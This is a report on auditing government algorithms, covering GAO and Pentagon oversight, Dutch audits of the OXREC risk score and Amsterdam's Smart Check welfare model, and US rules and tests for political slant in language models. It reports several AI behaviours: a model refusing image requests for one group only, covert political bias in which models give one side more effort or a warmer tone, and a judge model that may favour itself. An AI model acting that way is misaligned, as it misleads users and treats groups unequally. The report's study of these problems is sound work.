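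| Budget | Congress, after a request from the president | Congress, as a separate item; they may object to the president's request | Congress, within the legislative branch's budget |
| Classified systems | Access, except to covert action | Access, but some department heads can block an inquiry on security grounds | Access by law, but no right to sue for foreign intelligence records |
| Power to compel | Can demand agency records; must ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders | Can demand agency records and subpoena outsiders | Can demand agency records, sue for them and subpoena some outside records |

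In 2021, GAO published a framework of questions for auditors on governance, data, performance and monitoring. In 2023, it found errors and gaps in agencies' AI inventories and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In one, GAO asked the White House budget office for guidance that would, among other things, identify GAO's suggested "best practices for addressing discriminatory impact". By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI rules. In that survey, GAO counted 94 government-wide requirements and ten bodies that oversee or advise on federal AI, all within the executive branch. Officials at the White House's budget and science offices declined to meet the auditors, though the science office sent written comments.

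These reports mostly cover management, such as whether an agency has a plan, a complete list of systems and enough skilled staff. A department could have all of these and still run a chatbot with a political slant. GAO's work is therefore a good basis for deciding what to inspect, but a watchdog would also have to test how the systems behave.

GAO has a legal right to agency records but does not always get them. It spent 18 months auditing how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, handled data at six agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four supplied incomplete information and that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that two agencies disputed GAO's authority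 to investigate. The auditors could not establish how far DOGE's access went or whether its staff had followed security rules. A department could similarly withhold the system prompt and logs from an AI audit. A watchdog could respond by treating a refusal as a failed audit, if the law attached a consequence to failure, such as a stop on further spending.

### Who checks classified AI

The Defense Department is exempt from the federal AI inventories, but its officials told GAO that it had 378 AI uses as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the department, mentions automatic target recognition, AI agents and Maven, a system that picks out objects in images and video. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is responsible both for developing and deploying AI and for overseeing its responsible use. The same official therefore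 has a reason to move fast and must also decide when a system is not ready, while the department's strategy puts speed first.

The internal check was also thinly staffed. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and that its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. During that period, four parts of the department had problems that joint advice could have eased. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected systems, and a majority reported at least first steps towards oversight. But the survey relied on the systems' users, who may not know the systems' faults.

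The department accepted GAO's two new recommendations, on staffing and on a charter for the council. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two earlier recommendations that remain open. The privacy board's remit is counterterrorism, so it would not cover a model that helps select targets in a conventional war. The department's inspector general could examine such a model, but the defence secretary can stop the inquiry on national security grounds and must then explain the decision to Congress.

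### Should the watchdog be insulated at all?

Chief Justice John Roberts made the democratic case against insulated agencies in Slaughter, in a passage that New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Victory! SCOTUS Upends Humphrey’s Executor, Restores President’s Power to Remove Officers* (2026) quotes with approval. He argued that officials whom the president can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Suppose voters elect a government that promises to use AI to speed up benefit decisions, and a watchdog head the previous government appointed blocks the system. The government can't keep its promise, and voters can't remove the official who blocked it.

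This argument is weaker against an agency that only reports on the government's own conduct. Voters need accurate information to hold a president to account, and a president who can fire the auditor can keep some of it from them. When America.gov's chatbot stopped answering questions about the 2020 election, a watchdog head whom the president could fire at will would have had good reason not to publish the chatbot's settings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her Slaughter dissent, quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026), that the ruling turns the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

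Critics also fear capture, in which an agency comes to serve those it is supposed to check. An AI watchdog would be especially exposed because it would recruit from the few companies with the necessary skills, and its staff might hope to return to them. Job protection makes a captured head harder to remove. But a head whom the president can dismiss at any time is open to presidential pressure, and a large supplier can lobby the White House instead of the agency. Limiting staff's later employment with suppliers and publishing methods that outsiders can repeat address capture more directly.

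Some legislators want to put the auditors inside the agencies. FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies to combat discrimination* describes a Democratic bill under which every agency that uses, funds or oversees AI would need a civil rights office that employs technologists and reports to Congress. Its staff would know the agency's systems well, and elected leaders would remain in charge, but the office would depend on the managers whose systems it tests.

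The objection is harder to answer when the watchdog checks political slant. An auditor has to decide which answers are neutral before saying that a chatbot leans to one side. If unelected experts could order changes, they would be deciding what a government may say about politics. Publishing every test question and answer would let others challenge the auditor's judgement, and the legislature could keep the choice of remedy for itself. A party-balanced board could approve the questions, though it might deadlock. Someone would still have to decide what counts as neutral if the matter were left to elected officials. An executive order of July 2025 already calls for ideological neutrality in the AI models that federal agencies buy, and the officials who apply it answer to the president.

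## Dutch government algorithms: finding unequal treatment in decisions

The Netherlands has unusually detailed public evidence of group bias in government algorithms, much of it following a scandal over childcare benefits. The national government had used an algorithm to profile parents by their risk of fraud. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Dutch privacy regulator found the tax office's approach "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation". Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* lists later cases that the regulator criticised, including fraud detection in unemployment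 benefits and student grants. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) also condemned the student-grant system as discriminatory.

### What a review of documents can find

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national government's auditor, drew up a framework for algorithms in 2021 because the government had no list of basic requirements of its own. The framework covers governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general IT security. The auditors read an organisation's documents, interview its staff and rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard counts as a high risk unless the context or another measure reduces that risk, according to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* by van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two of the Court's staff.

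In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms then in use. Three met all the basic requirements: one that decides whether a driver is medically fit, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks benefit payments. The other six fell short in different ways. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. The office for identity data could not verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly, which the Court warned could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

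Most of these findings, like those in GAO's reports in the United States, concern management. The Netherlands Court of Audit established that the police did not test for bias, but not whether the forecasts were biased. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that auditors have no standard way to judge how an organisation should deal with bias. The Court also found the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because it seemed at odds with the government's promise to act.

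In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. Only 5% of these appeared in the Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch government bodies describe their systems. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half the systems, and for 35% of those in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations. The gap in the register is less serious than the 5% suggests, because 167 of the systems were still experiments, 141 had ended, and about two-thirds mainly served internal processes, but outsiders can't tell which of the missing systems are harmless. The organisations also classified their own systems, as in the EU institutions' inventory, and the Court concluded that they have an incentive to choose a low risk class.

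### A risk score that was wrong for seven years

One high-stakes tool missing from the register was OXREC, which the Dutch probation service uses when it advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. OXREC uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, income and drug use, to calculate the probability that a person will reoffend within one or two years. Staff had to complete it for every person they advised on, and ran it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined it in 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

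The inspectors read the program's source code and compared it with the formula that OXREC's developers had published. They found three errors:

- The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison. It therefore estimated too low a risk for prisoners and too high a risk for the others.
- The weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowered the estimate for people with such problems.
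- The software treated anyone imprisoned for less than six months as never imprisoned. For this group, the error happened to cancel out the swapped formulas.

The program's version history showed that all three errors dated from 2018, when the service began to use OXREC. The inspectors also found faults that correcting the code would not have fixed. Researchers at Oxford University had trained OXREC on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. When it was tested on 15,401 Dutch people before the service began using it, OXREC had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and greatly overestimated their risk. The developers then scaled down everyone's result by the same factor instead of retraining the tool on Dutch data. The Dutch version also has no question about serious mental illness, so it calculates every score as if the person had none.

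To estimate the faults' combined effect, the inspectors scored all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers with and without them. The risk category for general reoffending was too low in 14.4% of the combinations and too high in 6.7%. Each combination counts equally, whether it fits thousands of suspects or none, so the sum, about 21%, is not the share of people whom the tool misjudged. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), nevertheless puts incorrect risk assessments at about a quarter. Recalculating the scores in the real case files would have given the true share. The inspectors also did not investigate whether the errors changed any advice or sentence.

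Reading the code was a form of white-box access, but black-box access could have exposed the swapped formulas years earlier. Anyone who could enter an invented person into the software could have compared the result with a hand calculation. This check takes little effort, although it works only where a published formula gives the right answer. The probation service had no software tests good enough to catch the error.

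The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid advised the probation service to repair OXREC quickly or suspend it. The service had warned that a suspension would badly disrupt its work, but Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that it stopped using the tools after the findings came out. The service had also argued that OXREC was not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate disagreed and classed it as a high-risk system under the AI Act. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues in a Dutch law journal, uses OXREC to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. The dispute did not delay the inspection because the inspectorate's mandate covers all algorithms, but a watchdog limited to AI might first have had to establish that OXREC qualified.

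### Proxies

The probation service had removed migration background from OXREC because using it would have been direct discrimination. The Dutch version instead applies to everyone the same fixed fraction of the weight that the original gave to migrants. But the tool still uses a neighbourhood score and the person's income level. Either could act as a *proxy*, a variable that partly reveals which group someone belongs to. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned of this in 2020, and both the service and the responsible minister rejected the criticism without showing why the neighbourhood score was not a proxy.

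The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both variables likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The service had never compared OXREC's accuracy with and without them. It had argued that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors answered that a variable with so little influence is unlikely to improve the predictions much. The service's argument therefore also weakened the case for keeping the score. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the state secretary for justice acknowledged that the two variables might lead to indirect discrimination but noted that their use can be justified under strict conditions.

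The inspectorate concluded that the current use of these variables was unlawful. It did not measure whether OXREC overestimated the risk of people with a migration background, which would have required data on each person's background and later offences. Its finding therefore concerns the score's inputs, and the size of any group bias in the results remains unknown.

### Three measures of equal treatment

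Amsterdam's city government measured the results of one of its tools, Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. The model calculated a score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The designers left nationality, gender and age out of the model.

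For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists obtained the model's code and designed tests that the city ran on its own data. The table shows the test results for the first version. A "true case" is an application that warranted an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
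| False positive rate: share of applicants who were not true cases but whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision: share of flagged applicants who were true cases | 60.4% | 66.7% |

A *difference in selection rates* shows which group is investigated more often. By this measure, the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants. A city might want equal selection rates because an investigation is a burden even for someone who has done wrong. But if mistakes are more common in one group, the city would have to investigate people in the other group on weaker suspicion to keep the rates equal.

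A *difference in error rates* shows which group the model's mistakes harm more. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely than Dutch applicants to face an investigation. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply that the model also missed a larger share of the true cases among Dutch applicants (about 56%) than among non-Dutch applicants (about 41%), so it was more lenient towards Dutch applicants on both measures.

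A score has *equal meaning* if people with the same score are equally likely to be true cases, whatever their group. For a tool that only flags people or leaves them alone, this amounts to equal precision: the same share of flags is correct in each group. Officials need this to treat all flags alike. By this measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often wrong. A critic and a defender of Smart Check could both have cited correct figures from the same test.

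### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from the *base rate*, the share of a group who are true cases. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with a base rate of 10% in the first and 20% in the second. In both groups, a tool has a precision of 60% and misses 40% of the true cases.

In the first group, the tool catches 60 of the 100 true cases. Its precision is 60%, so it flags 100 people in total, 40 of them innocent. The group has 900 innocent people, so the false positive rate is 40/900, or about 4.4%. In the second group, the tool catches 120 of the 200 true cases and flags 200 people, 80 of them innocent. The false positive rate is 80/800, or 10%. An innocent person in the second group is therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in the first, even though a flagged person is equally likely to be a true case in either group.

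The general formula follows from the definitions. If *p* is the base rate, *PPV* the precision, *FNR* the share of true cases that the tool misses and *FPR* the false positive rate, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Multiplying the last factor by *p* gives the true cases that the tool catches. The middle factor is the number of innocent people it flags for each true case it catches, so multiplying by that gives the innocent people flagged, and dividing by 1 − *p* turns this into a share of all innocent people. If the precision and the share of missed cases are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags an innocent person or catches no true cases.

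Better programming cannot remove this conflict, so someone has to decide which inequality to accept. The designers could lower the second group's false positive rate to 4.4% by making the tool flag fewer people in that group. If precision stayed at 60%, the tool would then miss about 73% of the group's true cases instead of 40%. To keep the missed cases at 40%, they would need a more accurate tool for that group, with a precision of about 77%, and its flags would then be correct more often than flags in the first group.

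The formula does not prove Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one measure "will always result in increased bias according to another". A crude tool can often improve on several measures at once, for example by using better data, before the conflict between them limits further progress. An agency should therefore not accept "the measures conflict" as an excuse for a large gap until the operator has tried to build a more accurate tool.

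### Amsterdam corrects one bias and finds another

Amsterdam chose a fourth measure, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group. The city reasoned that a wrongful investigation does harm and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

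By the city's measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which few governments do before they introduce such a system. The Pulitzer Center reports that the caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that the model had copied its staff's prejudices.

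The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to past applicants who were Western nationals and had warranted an investigation, or who were non-Western nationals and had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and mistakes, and the gap between the groups almost disappeared. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

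By then the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. A council that represented benefit recipients had rejected it, arguing that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so checking every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate. None of the fairness measures can test that objection, because a tool can treat every group equally and still be too intrusive.

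In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November the city announced the end of the project.

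Lighthouse Reports had a likely explanation for the extra investigations but not for the reversed bias. More than half of the training cases had warranted an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for live use. The bias may have reversed because the new applicants differed from the old ones, and chance may have contributed because the pilot was so short. The model had replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could no longer compare the two. Leaving some applications to caseworkers would have shown whether the new bias was better or worse than the old one.

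An audit before launch would have passed the reweighted model on the city's own measure, and only monitoring revealed the reversal. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. But even after an update in September 2025, the page still includes the city's statements from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff.

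### People nobody investigated

A welfare office learns whether an application contained a serious mistake only if someone investigates it. In Amsterdam's tests, an unflagged applicant counted as a correct result if a caseworker also saw no reason to investigate, so mistakes that both the model and the caseworker missed were counted as correct. The same missing information also affects the false positive rate, because calculating it requires the number of innocent people in the whole group. The city's own measure was more practical because it needs only the outcomes of flagged applicants and the size of each group.

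Missing outcomes can also make groups with the same base rate appear to differ. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% of the applications in each group contain serious mistakes. Investigators check 200 random applications from the first group and 400 from the second, and find 20 mistakes in the first and 40 in the second. If the office counts all unchecked applications as correct, its records show base rates of 2% and 4%. A model trained on those records would predict twice as much risk for the second group, and an auditor who used the same records would confirm the difference.

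The remedy is to investigate a random sample of applications, whatever the model's score. At the 3% fraud rate that Amsterdam's council cited, 1,000 random investigations would find about 30 fraudulent applications and subject 970 other people to scrutiny. Re-examining files without consequences for the applicants, as Amsterdam did for flagged applications, would reduce that burden. The problem is harder to solve for probation tools, because records of reoffending include only the people the police caught.

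### Sensitive data and small groups

Amsterdam could not legally give journalists its applicants' records, so it ran their tests and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that the city could have supplied false numbers, though it saw no sign of this. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. A public watchdog with the right to run its own tests on the records would be less vulnerable to falsified results. The AI Act's widened exception for correcting bias gives government bodies themselves more room to use ethnicity data.

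Even complete records may group people in ways that hide unequal treatment. A comparison by citizenship counts Dutch citizens whose parents migrated as Dutch, although the childcare scandal harmed many people like them. Some organisations never check for unequal treatment. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never tested its welfare-fraud model for bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports spent two years seeking that model's training data, model file and code, and its investigation found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

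Better questioning techniques do not fill these gaps. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the most informative inputs for testing a language model. On a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, it needed 144 queries to estimate the gap between groups to within 0.02, while a standard sampling method needed 5,956. But the method assumes that the auditor already has the correct answer and the group for every input, and access to the model's weights would not supply these either.

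Bias against small groups is hard to measure even with perfect data. If a tool wrongly flags 5 of 50 innocent people in a group, its measured false positive rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The auditor could not tell whether the group was worse off than one with a rate of 4.4%. If the tool wrongly flags 80 of 800, the range narrows to roughly 8% to 12%. Amsterdam's totals also covered one characteristic at a time, so they could not reveal a bias that affected only, say, young mothers without Dutch citizenship. Pooling several years of decisions would help if the tool had not changed during that time.

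### Officials who follow the score

Governments often defend such tools by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, but the tool may influence that person. The probation service told its staff that OXREC should only support their judgement, yet staff also heard in a training podcast that their judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. The software showed them the score immediately before prompting them for their conclusion, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid warned that this order could bias their conclusions towards the score.

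Staff reached the same risk category as OXREC in 78% of cases. This does not prove that they deferred to the tool, because its score was based on many of the same facts they considered, and the inspectors could not establish what staff would have decided without it. Some of the five employees interviewed said they gave OXREC as much weight as their own assessment or let it settle doubtful cases, while others felt free to depart from it. The service could measure OXREC's influence by having staff record a judgement before they see the score and then counting how often they change it.

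*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people who had grown used to direct answers from an AI system became worse at noticing even its obvious errors. Spatola, a psychologist, recommends testing whether officials can still detect a system's failures after using it for some time. An agency could do this safely by inserting wrong scores into training cases. OXREC's faults went undetected for seven years, which fits his concern but is weak evidence of inattention. They typically shifted the estimate for general reoffending by about five or six percentage points, which hardly anyone could have noticed in a single case.

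An auditor also has to compare the final decisions for each group, not just the scores, because a tool with equal error rates will still lead to unequal decisions if officials accept high scores for migrants but question them for other people. In Amsterdam's pilot, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision, and the city trained its staff not to trust the model too much. The inspectors found the probation service's OXREC estimates in 97 published court rulings, and the judges had no way of knowing that the software had swapped its formulas.

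## Political slant: the US neutrality rule and government tests of Chinese models

An auditor looking for political slant often can't verify a finding the way a welfare office can check a flagged application for mistakes, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The US government nevertheless requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump's July 2025 Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles.

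### Two principles for federal chatbots

*Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and science, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. *Ideological neutrality* means that it is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order's only example of one is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

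The order cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. An auditor can easily test for this by sending the same request with only the group changed. The ban on intentional judgements is harder to enforce, because the auditor must prove what the developer meant to do. The EU's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques is hard to enforce for the same reason.

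The exception for visible judgements is also open to dispute. The order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results, so a company that told its model to favour one party could publish the instruction and claim to comply. An agency could reply that the model was still partisan, but the order does not make clear whether the exception or the requirement to be nonpartisan takes precedence.

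Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo he issued that December as director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. He repeated both principles but dropped DEI as the example. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for complaints about outputs, and a "card" that typically summarises the model's training, known risks and test scores. An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, for instance in a chatbot that serves the public. The optional list includes:

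- system prompts and content filters
- training steps that affect accuracy, and any training outside the United States
- changes that the developer made to satisfy another government's rules
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests
- changes that a reseller made to the developer's model

Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practical. His memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models released under free open-source licences, but agencies should vet these models before using them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

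### Vendors that assess themselves

Each agency decides for itself whether a model complies. If a vendor refuses to correct a fault, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor must then pay for removing the model. But the memo does not set up a laboratory or an inspector, and nearly all the evidence it lists comes from the vendor.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that the government has left testing to companies that benefit from the results. She writes that an earlier budget office memo required independent evaluation of purchased AI, but Vought's memo does not mention such evaluation. Vought's memo also sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, and the card for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

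Hickok also objects that complaints about slanted answers usually go to the vendor. Vought's memo partly addresses this by directing agencies to give their staff a way to report such answers, but members of the public may still be able to complain only to the vendor.

Existing contracts are a larger gap. Agencies must add the new terms to these contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. Hickok reports that xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so Grok could remain in use under the old terms until about March 2027. A coalition that included her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had warned the budget office that Grok violated the order.

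She doubts that a language model can be "truthful" at all, since it reproduces patterns in its training data. That is less of an obstacle, because an auditor can count false answers without determining how the model arrived at them.

### The rule softens in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for many federal agencies, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into contract language. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the March draft let the government test models against undisclosed benchmarks and gave no standard for "ideological content". If a company tested its model for demographic bias, as some state laws increasingly require, the government might class the tests themselves as prohibited ideology. The rule against political slant could therefore discourage vendors from checking for demographic bias.

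The June draft kept the principles but removed the reference to DEI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft also required written notice before a termination would cost the vendor anything, and made the government disclose the basis for its finding. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the complaints that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had.

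GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that it replaces vendors' duty to supply a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found some earlier critics relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

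The vendor's duty is weaker, but the government can still test models without relying on the vendor's paperwork. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Keeping the test questions secret would stop vendors from training their models to pass, but would also stop them from challenging a bad test. An agency could publish its method and old questions and withhold only the new ones.

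Vendors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. If a slant were introduced after release, as happened with Grok in 2025, the government would learn of it quickly only if the vendor noticed and reported it or the government was running its own tests. The order and Vought's memo still apply alongside the clause.

### Matched prompts, answer keys and translations

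Early studies of slant gave language models political questionnaires. These are easy to run but unreliable, because rewording a question can change the answer, as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Questionnaires also differ from what citizens usually ask of a government chatbot, such as explaining a policy or drafting a letter.

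A *matched-prompt test* gives a model pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for a speech supporting stricter gun control and one for a speech supporting gun rights. The auditor scores the answers and compares the averages for the two sides. Refusals are the easiest to count. Caveats also matter because a model may write both speeches but add a warning to only one. Tone scores can pick up loaded words, and depth scores can show that one side got five developed arguments and the other got two.

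People would take too long to read thousands of answers, so another language model usually scores them. If the scoring model is slanted, it may rate answers with the same slant as balanced. An agency should have people from different political parties score a sample without seeing the model's scores, and should repeat the scoring with a model from another company.

Auditors can avoid some of this difficulty by asking factual questions with known answers and checking whether the model's errors favour one side. This works for the result of an election but not for whether taxes are too high. Auditors can also ask a model the same question in different languages. If it gives conflicting accounts of a border dispute in Chinese and English, at least one is inaccurate. But the difference does not prove that anyone ordered it, since the text the model learned from may also differ between the two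 languages.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of requests from one political side and 6% from the other. An auditor who sends 100 prompts from each side would expect four refusals for one and six for the other, a difference that often arises by chance.

By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, the number of prompts needed on each side is approximately

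n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The term in square brackets is the amount the results vary by chance. For rates of 4% and 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004, or about 1,900 prompts per side. Detecting a gap between 4% and 8% would take only about 550 per side, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

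The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. A set of 1,900 prompts about 20 topics provides less information than 1,900 prompts about different topics, because a model that refuses one request about abortion will probably refuse similar ones. Analysing the prompts as pairs can reduce the number needed, since both halves of a pair are about equally difficult. But an agency that wants separate results for each topic or party needs enough prompts for each one.

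### What the developers measured

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, both published tests of political slant in late 2025. OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily partisan. A language model scored each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political anger
- giving political opinions as the model's own
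- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That percentage covers all traffic, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often a political question gets a slanted answer. As Phan and colleagues point out, OpenAI also scored each answer on its own and did not check whether paired requests got equally helpful answers. This method can miss a mild caveat that looks harmless in any single answer but appears only when the user is conservative.

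Anthropic sent 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics to several models and counted how often each model helped both sides to a similar degree. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used a Claude model as the main judge, which could have favoured Claude, but Gemini and Grok still scored higher. Anthropic also released the prompts, so outsiders can repeat the test. The 1,350 pairs are fewer than the 1,900 needed to detect a two-point gap in refusals, although pairing the requests may reduce the number needed.

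### Slant that no single answer reveals

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, studied what they call *covert political bias*, in which a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently in tone, emphasis or effort. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote ten charges against the religion, each under its own heading. Asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and attributed the harms to extremist movements or particular governments. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

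The test used 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Each model had to argue both for and against every topic. A judge compared the two answers in each pair against a list of 38 techniques, such as cherry-picking facts or demanding stricter proof from one side, to score *sentiment consistency*. The judge also rated how directly each answer did the task, to score *helpfulness consistency*. A model needs both, because it can be balanced but useless if it hedges on everything, and a model that argues whatever the user wants is helpful but slanted each time.

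The table sets these scores beside the results when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's published test on the same models. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
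| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness on one test and 38% on another. Vought's memo lets the vendor choose which test to submit.

The 38% is weaker evidence of political slant than it seems. The sentiment score measures how much two answers differ but not which side they favour, so a model could lean left on guns and right on taxes and still score badly. Some pairs may also deserve different answers. Obama and Reagan governed in different decades and made different mistakes, so an honest critic would not write symmetrical essays about them. GPT-5.5 was also both the judge and one of the models judged. Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order, which makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 simply favoured itself but does not rule out a slant that all the judges share.

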